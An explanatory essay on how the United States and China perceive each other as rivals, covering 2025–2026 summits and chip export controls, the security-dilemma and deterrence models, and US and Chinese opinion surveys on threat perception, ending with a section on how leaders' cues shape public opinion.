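# How the United States and China See Each Other as Adversaries, and How Their Leaders' Words Shape the Debate on AI Competition

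## The two governments, who speaks for them, and the terms used

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its chief AI rival. In September 2026 Donald Trump, the American president, hosted Xi Jinping, China's leader, for a three-day summit in Washington. CBS News described Trump's "unusual warmth" toward Xi in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 26 September, just after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" for AI. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (Al Jazeera, 2026) reports him saying that people who wanted to slow AI down were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

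A president can get on well with a foreign leader and still want to beat his country, so the two attitudes don't contradict each other. But the second remark turned a question about the safety of a technology into a question about China. One explanation starts with what political scientists call threat perception, in this case the judgement by people in each country that the other has both the ability and the intention to harm them. A state can provoke that judgement even by steps it takes only for its own safety. What leaders say then strengthens or softens the judgement, which affects the arguments people find persuasive about whether to regulate AI, who may buy the chips, and how fast companies should build. If both governments act on the belief that they are in a race, they may bring one about.

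Any of these links could be weak. The first has at least some surface support on AI safety. A week before the summit, PBS News published *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), whose headline continued "They each see the other as the problem". The second is less obvious, since Trump's friendliness towards Xi in September did not visibly soften what he said about AI two days later.

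### Who speaks for the United States

On the American side, the president's words matter most, because he conducts foreign policy and the departments that set tariffs and license exports answer to him. He talks a great deal, often off the cuff, and his informal remarks can matter more than his speeches. Before his talks with Xi on 24 September, Trump set out his policy on social media, writing that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and adding "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). At the welcome ceremony he made only a passing reference to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

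Members of his cabinet disagree on AI policy. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, favours modest, voluntary safeguards on AI, and is part of a team that the Los Angeles Times described as divided over whether to regulate it at all. In November Bessent said he was frustrated with the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, for its delays in restricting sales to China of certain chips made by Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an article from the aggregator Head Topics that draws on the Associated Press for this point, also quotes Trump's reply when reporters asked about the split: "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

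Congress makes the laws and holds hearings, and its members speak for themselves. As Trump was greeting Xi at the airfield, Roger Wicker, a member of Trump's Republican Party who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, called Xi "a brutal, unelected and oppressive dictator", according to an AFP report that NDTV published as *Xi Jinping Lands In US For Key State Visit, Trump Receives Him*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was closer to Trump's position on AI. He accepted the need for "some guardrails" but did not want the country to "lose our edge".

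The heads of the AI companies hold no public office, but they build the systems under discussion and the president listens to them. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. A day later Trump blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", the Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Several of these executives nevertheless attended the state dinner for Xi less than two weeks later. Two sources told AFP that Xi's delegation included no Chinese chief executives.

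The phrase "the United States said" is nearly always too vague. A senator's insult does not commit anyone to anything, and a position the president posts online may change within a week. A Commerce Department rule binds exporters from the day it takes effect, so a foreign government has reason to give the rule more weight than the insult or the post.

### Who speaks for China

Xi is president of China, but his power comes mainly from his post as general secretary of the Communist Party. Below him, the Foreign Ministry speaks on relations with other states, and the Commerce Ministry speaks on trade. State media repeat and elaborate on the positions the leadership has settled on. The main outlets are Xinhua, the state news agency; People's Daily, the Party's newspaper; and Global Times, a more combative tabloid from the same publisher as People's Daily.

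The coordination is easy to see when Trump and Xi meet. After their talks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, People's Daily published Xinhua's official account as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The headline of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is the same except for an added clause about expert opinion. Both articles use the image of a "giant ship" that the two leaders must steer together. The experts Global Times interviewed repeated Xi's call for practical steps to carry out what the leaders had agreed.

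Government offices can coordinate and still differ in tone. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the United States tightened its chip rules. China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry both objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. But the official summary of Xi's conversation with Trump did not mention chips, as The Straits Times noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Differences between Bessent's and Lutnick's statements most likely reflect disagreement. A division of labour is a more plausible explanation when a Chinese ministry complains and the leader stays gracious, though outsiders can rarely prove it.

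Officials choose these words carefully, so small differences matter. American policy is that the United States "does not support" independence for Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. At the White House in September, Xi urged Trump to "oppose" it instead, which The Business Times, in *‘Under human control’*, described as his most explicit call yet for a change in the American position. In the Chinese account of the November meeting, Trump still used "does not support". Xinhua published that account, and the White House had not yet released its own when the first reports appeared. Much of what one leader says in private becomes known only through the other side's summary, so these accounts deserve some caution.

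Chinese officials probably disagree more than their public statements suggest. In September, an American official told the Los Angeles Times that concern was growing within China over whether either government could contain AI. Chinese officials seldom voice such disagreement publicly under their own names, so the public record makes them look more united than American officials.

### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 midterms

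In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan that aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Americans writing about an AI race later cited the plan often. The trade war began in 2018, when Trump, then in his first term, put tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods and China retaliated. In October 2022, under President Joe Biden, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

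Trump returned to office in January 2025 and raised tariffs on China steeply that spring. China again responded with tariffs of its own. Negotiators met in Geneva in May and agreed to undo some of these measures. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), which presents the deal as an American victory, says China would cut its tariffs and drop its retaliation, while the United States kept a baseline tariff. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which says the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. China published an action plan on the global governance of AI at about the same time. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) found the Chinese document less adversarial, with its talk of openness and international dialogue.

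In October 2025 China's Commerce Ministry announced broad controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Trump threatened to cancel a planned meeting with Xi. They still met in South Korea, and the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" the controls.

Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September, and in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027 and agreed to talk about AI incidents, but left the larger disputes unresolved. After the May meeting, the White House adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Chinese officials were using the same phrase in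 November.

On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. The Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to high prices, the war with Iran and worries about corruption. The result is therefore hard to read as a verdict on China policy, though it changes who will run the committees that oversee that policy. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued the chip rule that Beijing objected to. It requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips remotely through data centres in third countries. According to Head Topics, it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

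### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Some writers define it more strictly. *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, an autumn 2025 essay by Michael Froman, uses the term for a system that improves itself and surpasses human cognitive power. Froman is president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

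Superintelligence, in its technical sense, is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The word gained a second use in September 2026, when Trump told reporters that the technology's name had "officially" changed from AI to SI, for "Super Intelligence". The Daily Beast covered the announcement in *Angry Trump Cuts Off Female Reporter to Go On Crackpot Rant*. Trump uses the term to mean AI in general, including the systems people already use. The White House said Xi had agreed to the term, but the Chinese account of the November meeting still uses "artificial intelligence".

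Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, in this rivalry mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. To justify its controls, the United States says such chips could strengthen China's military and its AI. China objects that the controls hold back its companies, but it has export controls of its own. According to Froman, its rare-earth rules of October 2025 put a product made anywhere in the world under Chinese jurisdiction if Chinese heavy rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of it.

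Nationalist framing presents an issue as a contest between one's own nation and a rival over standing, survival or honour. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is a clear example. Xi's boast in his New Year's address that Chinese technology had "reached new heights" in 2025 does not qualify, because the passage mentions no rival. His remarks at the White House in September are harder to classify. *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump’s summitry* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that competition between the two countries should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match that one side must lose. Xi openly describes a contest with a rival here, but he denies that either country's survival or honour depends on the result.

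### Three things "AI race" can mean

The phrase "AI race" is ambiguous, and much of the argument about whether there is one comes from people using it in different senses.

In its mildest sense, "race" refers to commercial competition. Companies try to sell more chips, attract more users or get their models into more factories. Sales and downloads measure success, several firms can do well at once, and the competition continues after one of them pulls ahead. Xi used the word this way in the same New Year's address, when he said that China's large AI models had been competing in "a race to the top", referring mostly to Chinese firms competing with each other.

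A much stronger claim is that the two countries are competing for a decisive technological lead, usually by way of AGI, and that whichever gets there first will hold an advantage the other can't undo. Froman questions this. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had put China perhaps three to six months behind, and Froman asks how anyone would know that AGI had arrived, and what the winner could do in six months that would leave it in a categorically different position. These are good questions, but his own definition of AGI suggests a possible answer to the second. If a system can improve itself, a lead of a few months might grow instead of closing. Whether it would depends on the technology, and can't be settled from either government's rhetoric.

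The third sense is a military arms race, in which rivals build up their military capability in response to each other. Showing that one is under way requires evidence that each army is buying AI because the other is, not just that both are buying it. A country's success or failure in selling chatbots doesn't determine whether it is in an arms race.

A single decision can involve all three. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to vetted Chinese buyers and took a share of the sales, which is commerce. It held back the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, and DW described this as a bet that the United States could preserve its lead while China came to rely on older American technology. The H200 was exempted from restrictions that exist because American officials fear what the Chinese military would do with such chips. The following January, Chinese customs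 officials reportedly told companies not to buy the H200.

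## How each side comes to see the other as a threat

American officials defend the chip restrictions on military grounds, but Chinese officials see them as an attempt to keep China weak. Both sides may be sincere. The standard account of how two governments get into this position comes from two works by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, the book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) and the article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

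### The security dilemma and the spiral

No authority stands above states to protect them, so a government that feels unsafe has to protect itself. It buys weapons, finds allies, or stops selling useful goods to a possible enemy. Most of these steps make some other state less safe. This is called the security dilemma, and it can arise even when nobody misunderstands anything, because a missile bought only to deter an attack can still hit a foreign city.

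A spiral usually needs some misreading as well. Suppose one country builds up its forces because it is afraid. Its rival's officials can count the new weapons but can't see the fear, and since misplaced trust could be fatal, they assume the worst and build up too. The first country's leaders know they meant no harm and suppose the rival knows it as well. They think the rival has nothing to fear, so they conclude that it is arming to attack. They take this as proof that they were right to arm, and they arm more. The rival's officials reason the same way about them.

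Most of the damage comes from the leaders' belief that their own good intentions are obvious. This belief keeps them from seeing the rival's build-up as a sign of fear, so measures to calm that fear look pointless or dangerous to them.

In the 1978 article, Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Two nervous neighbours can both build fortresses without alarming each other. If attacking is easier and the weapons look alike, each side has reason to strike early and no good way to show that it won't. Advanced AI chips are hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because the same data centre can train a shopping assistant or military software, and it looks the same from outside either way. It is still unclear whether AI will favour attack or defence.

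### Why people misread a rival

People tend to explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. For example, someone who arrives late may blame the traffic but assume that a colleague who arrives late is careless. Officials do the same when they explain the behaviour of their own state and a rival's. Jervis added that they see a rival government as more unified and deliberate than it is, so they mistake accidents and quarrels between ministries for parts of a plan.

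Some American security specialists, for example, treat China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of ports, railways and pipelines abroad, as a coherent grand strategy. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) cites the China scholar Min Ye, who emphasises domestic motives, such as finding work for Chinese firms with too much capacity. The paper also warns that specialists in Chinese politics may make the opposite mistake and overlook that a programme begun for domestic reasons can still give China influence abroad.

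When both sides explain each other this way, their views mirror each other. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner described this in 1961, after a trip to the Soviet Union where he talked in Russian with ordinary people. They told him that the Americans were the aggressors and that the American government deceived its own people, which was roughly what Americans believed about the Soviet Union.

In *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012), Kenneth Lieberthal, who had worked on China in Bill Clinton's White House, and Wang Jisi of Peking University each described how his own country's leaders saw the other country. According to Wang, Chinese leaders believed that the United States wanted to preserve its global dominance, would hold China back to do so, and hoped to undermine Communist Party rule. Lieberthal described American officials who suspected that Beijing saw the relationship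 as a long contest in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Each side blamed the other for starting the rivalry and saw its own preparations as self-defense.

Lieberthal and Wang defined strategic distrust as the belief that the other side means to reach its long-term goals at your expense. They traced it to different political systems and values, poor understanding of how the other government makes decisions, and the narrowing gap in power between the two countries. Better information might improve that understanding, but it wouldn't stop the power gap from narrowing. Their study predates the trade war and the chip controls, so those can't have created the distrust, though they may well have deepened it.

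Once leaders see a rival as hostile, friendly acts do little to change their view. In the early 1960s the political scientist Ole Holsti studied the statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s. When the Soviet Union behaved less aggressively, Dulles attributed this to weakness and hardly changed his low opinion of Soviet intentions. On that reasoning, friendly acts were evidence that pressure was working rather than that the Soviet Union had become less hostile.

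Lin and Ralston tested something similar for China. In December 2022 they surveyed about 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public. Everyone read that Wang Yi, then China's foreign minister, had said that concerns about the Belt and Road in Africa were overstated. Some people read only that. The others also read one of three reasons, which the researchers assigned at random:

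- China was waiving and restructuring African debts.
- Everyone could gain from the programme, including the United States.
- The United States invests in Africa too, so it was only fair to let China do so.

Respondents then rated the threat from 0 to 6. The news about debt lowered the rating by half a point among think tank researchers. The promise of mutual gains lowered it by about the same amount among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts. The appeal to fairness instead raised the rating by about 0.23 points among policymakers and the public. None of the messages lowered the rating among policymakers as a group.

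That last result resembles the Dulles case, but I wouldn't judge the policymakers too harshly. Someone who has dealt with foreign ministries for years may be right to ignore a press conference. Only 255 policymakers took part, split across four versions of the text, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. The fairness result is harder to explain away. Chinese officials appeal to fairness all the time, and Lin and Ralston suggest that Americans who don't regard China as an equal hear a request for equal treatment as a demand for more than China is due.

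### The October 2022 chip controls, read twice

The Commerce Department's rule of 7 October 2022 restricted sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China and required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese chip plants. American officials justified the rule mainly on military grounds, arguing that China was using such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and run surveillance that violated human rights. They also pointed to China's policy of merging civilian and military research, which made it hard to trust a civilian buyer.

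Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of chip generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The day after the rule came out, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls to protect its "sci-tech hegemony". In December China took the matter to the World Trade Organization. The following March Xi told a group of political advisers that Western countries, led by the United States, were practising "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. The United States described its actions as a necessary response to China's conduct, while China described them as the behaviour of a hegemon.

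China responded with restrictions of its own. In May 2023, citing security, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron. In July it announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. The exchange of restrictions sped up in 2025. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Ten days later China's Commerce Ministry announced its rare-earth rules, which it later defended by citing the new American restrictions. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the Chinese rules a "global supply chain power grab".

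Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) note in *Surveying the Experts* that China had never before applied such rules to trade between other countries, and that the new rules resembled an American one. In December 2025 Lin and Hart, who work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 79 former American officials and China experts and asked what lay behind China's measures in the trade talks. About 65 per cent thought China's strategy was both offensive and defensive, and about 27 per cent thought it was primarily offensive. Fewer than 10 per cent thought it was mainly defensive, as Beijing says it is.

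The case fits Jervis's spiral in the order of events and in the way each side cited the other's last move. But the spiral in its pure form requires the rival to be wrong about intentions, and the Chinese were not entirely wrong, because a policy of keeping the largest possible lead does aim to hold China back. The two governments disagree mainly about the reason for doing so. American officials say they are holding back a military threat, while Chinese officials say the Americans can't bear to have an equal. Both motives may have been present in Washington in 2022, perhaps in different offices.

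### The case for firmness

Jervis contrasted the spiral model with what he called the deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive and the great danger is looking weak. Concessions to such a rival invite further demands, as they did with Germany in the 1930s. The two models lead to opposite advice, so a government that applies the wrong one makes things worse.

Several scholars think the United States and China have a real conflict that better communication won't remove. Taiwan is the clearest case. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons so that it can resist. Each side may misjudge how far the other would go, but they understand each other's aims well enough, and those aims are incompatible.

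The other argument is that shifts in power make promises hard to trust. A country that is growing stronger can promise to behave well, but nothing binds it to keep the promise once it is strong enough to do as it likes. Its rival knows this and has a reason to act while it still has the advantage. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon described this as a commitment problem and argued that it could lead even two rational, well-informed states to fight. John Mearsheimer, a prominent advocate of this general view, called his 2021 essay on the United States and China *The Inevitable Rivalry*, and if he is right, attempts at reassurance would mostly fail.

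In the CSIS survey, 77 per cent of the experts thought Beijing believed the United States would make at least some concessions over Taiwan, and 68 per cent agreed that China saw the United States as less committed to the island's defence than a year before. On the risk of a US-China war over Taiwan in the next three years, 41 per cent said it was higher than a year earlier and 24 per cent said it was lower. Someone who believes in deterrence would say that the perceived weakness was causing the danger. The published results don't show whether the same experts gave both answers, so it is a guess that the experts themselves linked the two.

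The most direct way to tell the two models apart is to give up something of value and watch how the other side responds. A frightened rival should relax, at least a little, and an aggressive one should take the concession and ask for more. But a patient aggressor would also relax for a while, and a frightened state may suspect a trick. If China's military programmes speed up after American moves and slow down when the Americans hold back, fear is probably driving them. If they keep to their own timetable whatever the United States does, fear of the United States is a poor explanation. It would also help to know whether China's demands stay the same as it grows stronger, and whether it passes up chances to gain by force that an aggressive state would take. Records of what leaders say in private would be the best evidence, but historians usually wait decades for those.

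I expect any honest test to give mixed results on Taiwan. Beijing claimed the island long before the chip controls and would still claim it if they were repealed, but how urgently it pursues that claim could depend on what it thinks the Americans are planning.

Observers can also easily get the facts of a rival's behaviour wrong before they start to assess its motives. Around 2010 many American commentators and officials said that China had become newly assertive. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, checked the claim in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013). He compared seven commonly cited episodes, including the Copenhagen climate talks and China's reaction to American arms sales to Taiwan, with China's earlier behaviour in similar situations. He found little that was new in most of them. The main exception was the South China Sea, where Chinese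 diplomacy had become tougher. Commentators had forgotten the earlier cases, picked the episodes that suited the story, and repeated one another.

Johnston's article is a good warning about how quickly a belief about intentions can spread, but it covers a short period. From late 2013, China built artificial islands in the South China Sea and put military facilities on them. Lin and colleagues at CSIS count two or three large, named Chinese exercises around Taiwan in each recent year. A critic who said in 2010 that China had changed was mostly wrong, but would have a much better case now.

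### What Americans say about China

Hardly any survey covers both the rival's ability and its intentions, the two parts of threat perception. Most measure whether people like the other country or which label they think fits it, and the answers depend a good deal on the wording.

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026) gives annual figures going back to 2005. Pew is a nonpartisan American polling organisation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of China fell from 52 per cent in 2011 to 26 per cent in 2019 and 14 per cent in 2023, then recovered to 27 per cent in March 2026. In the March 2026 survey of 3,507 adults, 71 per cent had an unfavourable opinion.

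The recovery is probably a bit larger than it looks. Pew used to ask this question by telephone and now asks it online. When it did both in the spring of 2020, 27 per cent of respondents viewed China favourably by phone and 19 per cent did online. People seem to be less polite about China online than with an interviewer, or at least more willing to give an opinion. So 27 per cent online in 2026 is a better result than 27 per cent by phone in 2020.

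In January 2026 Pew asked a larger sample of 8,512 adults whether China was an enemy, a competitor or a partner of the United States. "Competitor" won easily with 60 per cent. "Enemy" got 28 per cent, down from 42 per cent in 2024. The answers vary sharply by party and age:

| Group (including people who lean towards the party) | Enemy | Competitor | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans aged 18–49 | 32% | 57% | 10% |
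| Republicans aged 50 and over | 55% | 41% | 2% |
| Democrats aged 18–49 | 10% | 73% | 15% |
| Democrats aged 50 and over | 18% | 71% | 9% |

Older Republicans are the only group in which a majority calls China an enemy. Since 2024, the share who call it an enemy has dropped by 15 points among Republicans and 14 among Democrats. Republicans moved earlier, and nearly all the change between 2025 and 2026 came from Democrats.

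Young Republicans also feel less cold towards China than older ones do. In September 2026 Pew Research Center asked people to rate countries from 0 to 100, where 100 is the warmest. Its *Republicans’ Views of Some Countries and International Organizations Differ Widely by Age* (2026) reports that China's average rating was 23 among Republicans aged 50 and over and 35, which is still cold, among those under 35. Pew's *How Americans feel about G20 countries* (2026) shows that China, Saudi Arabia and Russia are the three members of that group of large economies towards which Americans feel coldest.

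The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank that has polled Americans on foreign policy for about fifty years, also finds that American views of China have warmed. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports its survey of 10–21 July 2026, in which Americans gave China 39 on the same kind of 0 to 100 scale. Kafura puts the 2024 score at 26, although the Council's report a year before his put it at 24. In the 2026 survey, 41 per cent called China's territorial ambitions a critical threat, down from 52 per cent in 2022, and 38 per cent would send American troops if China invaded Taiwan, down from 52 per cent in 2021.

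The Chicago Council on Global Affairs also asks whether the United States should undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively work to limit the growth of its power. Americans preferred cooperation by 57 to 40 per cent in 2026, down from 68 to 31 in 2019. Even in 2019, 63 per cent already described the two countries as rivals, so many evidently thought it possible to cooperate with a rival. Republicans are now split: 63 per cent of those who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement want to limit China's power, while 57 per cent of other Republicans prefer cooperation.

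Offering only two answers to a survey question exaggerates the disagreement. In 2024, when opinion was at its most hostile, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2024) also asked a version of the question with a third option, to cooperate with China when appropriate and limit it when appropriate. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans chose that option.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) lists some likely reasons why opinion softened. Democrats may dislike competition with China more when Trump is running it, Democrats and independents worry more about problems at home, and tariffs have made people think about prices. None of these reasons concerns China itself. The share of Americans who saw China's development as a world power as a critical threat fell from 58 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent in 2025, although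 China's power did not shrink in those two years. The next section considers how much of the change leaders caused.

Age may matter more in the long run. Jin and Kafura (2026) compare generations on that same question in *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China*. In 2025, 62 per cent of Americans born between 1946 and 1964 saw China's rise as a critical threat, compared with 34 per cent of those born from 1997 onwards. The younger group's share had fallen from 50 per cent in 2020. Five years of data can't rule out that young people will become more worried as they get older.

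NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reports a poll with the Chicago Council and Ipsos in which nearly eight in ten Americans said that China wants to be the dominant world leader. By 56 to 29 per cent, they saw the threat as more economic than military. When choosing a label for China, 37 per cent picked "rival" and 21 per cent "adversary". The Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council ran a later survey from 25 September to 5 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026), its respondents also believed that China wants to replace the United States as the leading power, and supporters of both parties considered it very important to avoid war. Respondents disliked the Chinese government but liked the Chinese people, and the Russians in Bronfenbrenner's account had drawn the same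 distinction about Americans.

Although Americans' feelings toward China have warmed, they still name it as the greatest threat to their country more often than any other nation. In the Ronald Reagan Institute's defence survey of November 2026, 36 per cent chose China, 21 per cent Russia and 13 per cent Iran, according to Daily Sabah's *Israel loses ground as US opposition to arms shipments surges* (2026).

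### Is there an American consensus?

Lin and Ralston think the common Washington claim that hostility to China is the one thing everybody agrees on was an exaggeration even in 2022, when public opinion was close to its most hostile. When they asked respondents whether the Belt and Road was a threat to the American national interest, policymakers rated the threat 0.82 to 1.07 points higher on the seven-point scale than academics, think tank researchers and the public did. The other groups averaged close to neutral. The policymakers were fairly senior people who had served under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Trump in his first term.

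The gap between Republicans and Democrats was only 0.28 points among the public but 1.05 among policymakers, which is some evidence against a bipartisan consensus among policymakers. Training also seems to matter, since security specialists saw more of a threat than other experts did and East Asia specialists saw less.

I find this convincing evidence that Americans disagree about how dangerous China is. It is weaker evidence about their views of China as a whole, because the question concerned one infrastructure programme that many of them had probably never thought about, and people with no opinion tend to pick the middle of the scale. The survey is also consistent with nearly everyone agreeing that China is a competitor, as Pew's figures suggest, but disagreeing about what to do. In the NPR poll, 7 in 10 Americans wanted to stop US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to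 China, while 62 per cent opposed significantly reducing trade in general.

### What Chinese people say about the United States

*Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026), from Emory University and the Carter Center, a nongovernmental organisation in Atlanta, presents the fullest recent survey of Chinese views of the United States. Between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026, 2,506 Chinese adults were asked how far they agreed with a statement that translates as "The United States poses a threat to China's national security." Seventy-three per cent agreed and 14 per cent disagreed. They rated the United States at 34 on the 0 to 100 scale of warmth, a little below the 39 that Americans gave China the following summer.

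Among respondents who saw a threat, 83 per cent worried about Taiwan, 80 per cent about American economic influence, and only 31 per cent about American political values such as democracy and human rights. Many people still saw shared interests in the areas that worried them. Three quarters of all respondents named trade as a common interest of the two countries, and 68 per cent named technological innovation.

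A pilot survey in July and August 2025 had found 61 per cent agreeing that the United States was a threat, so the figure seems to have risen by 12 points in a few months. Some of the rise may be real, because October 2025 was a bad month for relations. But the pilot had only 1,428 respondents, used slightly different wording, and was meant mainly to test the questions. The rise is also surprising because almost all the interviews in the main survey took place after Trump and Xi made their truce in South Korea on 30 October, when relations had started to improve.

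An earlier telephone survey found a change in the other direction. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports interviews with 1,002 adults in mainland China between 25 April and 16 June 2025. Of these, 17 per cent called the United States a friend and 83 per cent said it was not. The Geneva tariff deal was announced midway through the fieldwork. The share calling the United States a friend was 13 per cent before the announcement and 20 per cent after it, while support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 per cent. With so few people in each group, the rise in "friend" is only a little more than chance might produce, and people who answer the first call may differ from those whom interviewers reach weeks later. Still, both answers moved in the direction one would expect if a friendly act makes a rival less frightening.

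According to Kafura and colleagues, a survey by Tsinghua University in Beijing found in April 2024 that 81 per cent of Chinese people had an unfavourable view of the American government. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy reported an average score of 2.38 out of 5 for 2025, which Zeller and colleagues describe as a recent high. This seems to conflict with their own finding that feelings worsened during 2025, though Tsinghua may have run its survey at a different time of year. Zeller and colleagues also list older results next to their own, such as a 2020 Eurasia Group poll in which 39 per cent of Chinese people were favourable. These results can't be read as a single trend because they use different measures. A score of 34 on a scale of warmth, for example, does not mean that 34 per cent of people are favourable.

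When surveys offer a middle option, the two publics want almost the same thing. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, 60 per cent of Americans and 61 per cent of Chinese want their country to cooperate with the other when possible and limit its influence when necessary. Each public presumably considers its own position reasonable and may well find the other's alarming.

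### How far to trust the Chinese answers

Chinese survey respondents have reasons to be careful when a stranger asks about politics. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick compared two ways of measuring support for the Communist Party. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of people said they supported it. In a list experiment, people see several statements and say only how many they agree with, so nobody can tell what any one person thinks about the sensitive one. Support measured this way was between 50 and 70 per cent.

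Questions about the United States are less dangerous to answer than questions about the Party, but the safe answer is still usually the one that matches the official line. Surveys will therefore probably overstate hostility when the government is denouncing American containment. When the line changed after the Geneva deal, some people may have warmed to the United States, while others may simply have noticed that it was now acceptable to praise it. A direct question can't separate the two. State control of the media can also shape what people sincerely believe, so even an honest answer may reflect what the government has chosen to publish.

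There are signs that respondents are not just repeating the official line. Party officials warn constantly about Western political values, yet fewer than a third of those who saw an American threat in the Carter Center-Emory survey said those values were part of it. In the telephone survey, 71 per cent said that trade with the United States strengthens China's national security. Respondents to the same survey split three ways on whether China's economy is stronger than, weaker than or equal to that of the United States, which would be strange if everyone were trying to give the patriotic answer.

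Sampling is a more ordinary problem. Zeller and colleagues used a Chinese company's panel and filled quotas to match the population by age, gender and region, but people who join survey panels can differ from other people in ways that quotas don't fix. The agree-or-disagree format also tends to inflate agreement, since some people agree with almost any statement. Kafura and colleagues dialled mobile numbers at random, which is better, and reported a margin of error of about four points. Both surveys found that a large majority of Chinese people see the United States as unfriendly or threatening, and I would trust that finding more than the exact figure of 73 per cent.

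Even an accurate survey of the Chinese public would not show the views of the small group of leaders who make China's policy towards the United States. Outside pollsters cannot interview these leaders, so American experts have to guess at what they think. In the CSIS survey, about half of the experts thought that China regards the United States as a strategic competitor, and almost as many thought that China regards it as an adversary.

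## How leaders' words change opinion in their own country

Few Americans or Chinese have dealt with the other country's government. Most of what they believe about it comes from the news, and much of the news consists of what their own politicians say. Political scientists call a leader's statement an elite cue when people use it as a shortcut to form an opinion. Someone with no time to study China's currency policy, for example, can adopt a trusted politician's view of it.

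### Who hears a cue and who accepts it

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the usual starting point, argues that a message changes someone's mind only if the person hears it and then accepts it. People who follow politics closely are more likely to hear a message but less likely to accept it, because they know which side it comes from and reject much of what the other side says. People who ignore politics would accept almost anything but hear very little, so the people in between are often the easiest to persuade.

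If both parties say that China is dangerous, attentive voters have no reason to resist the message, and most come to share that view. The public splits if the parties disagree, because attentive voters follow their own side.

Leaders have more room to change opinion on foreign policy than on most subjects, because voters are less likely to have firm opinions about it and less able to check what they are told. A voter can check a claim about petrol prices at the pump, but not one about Chinese missiles.

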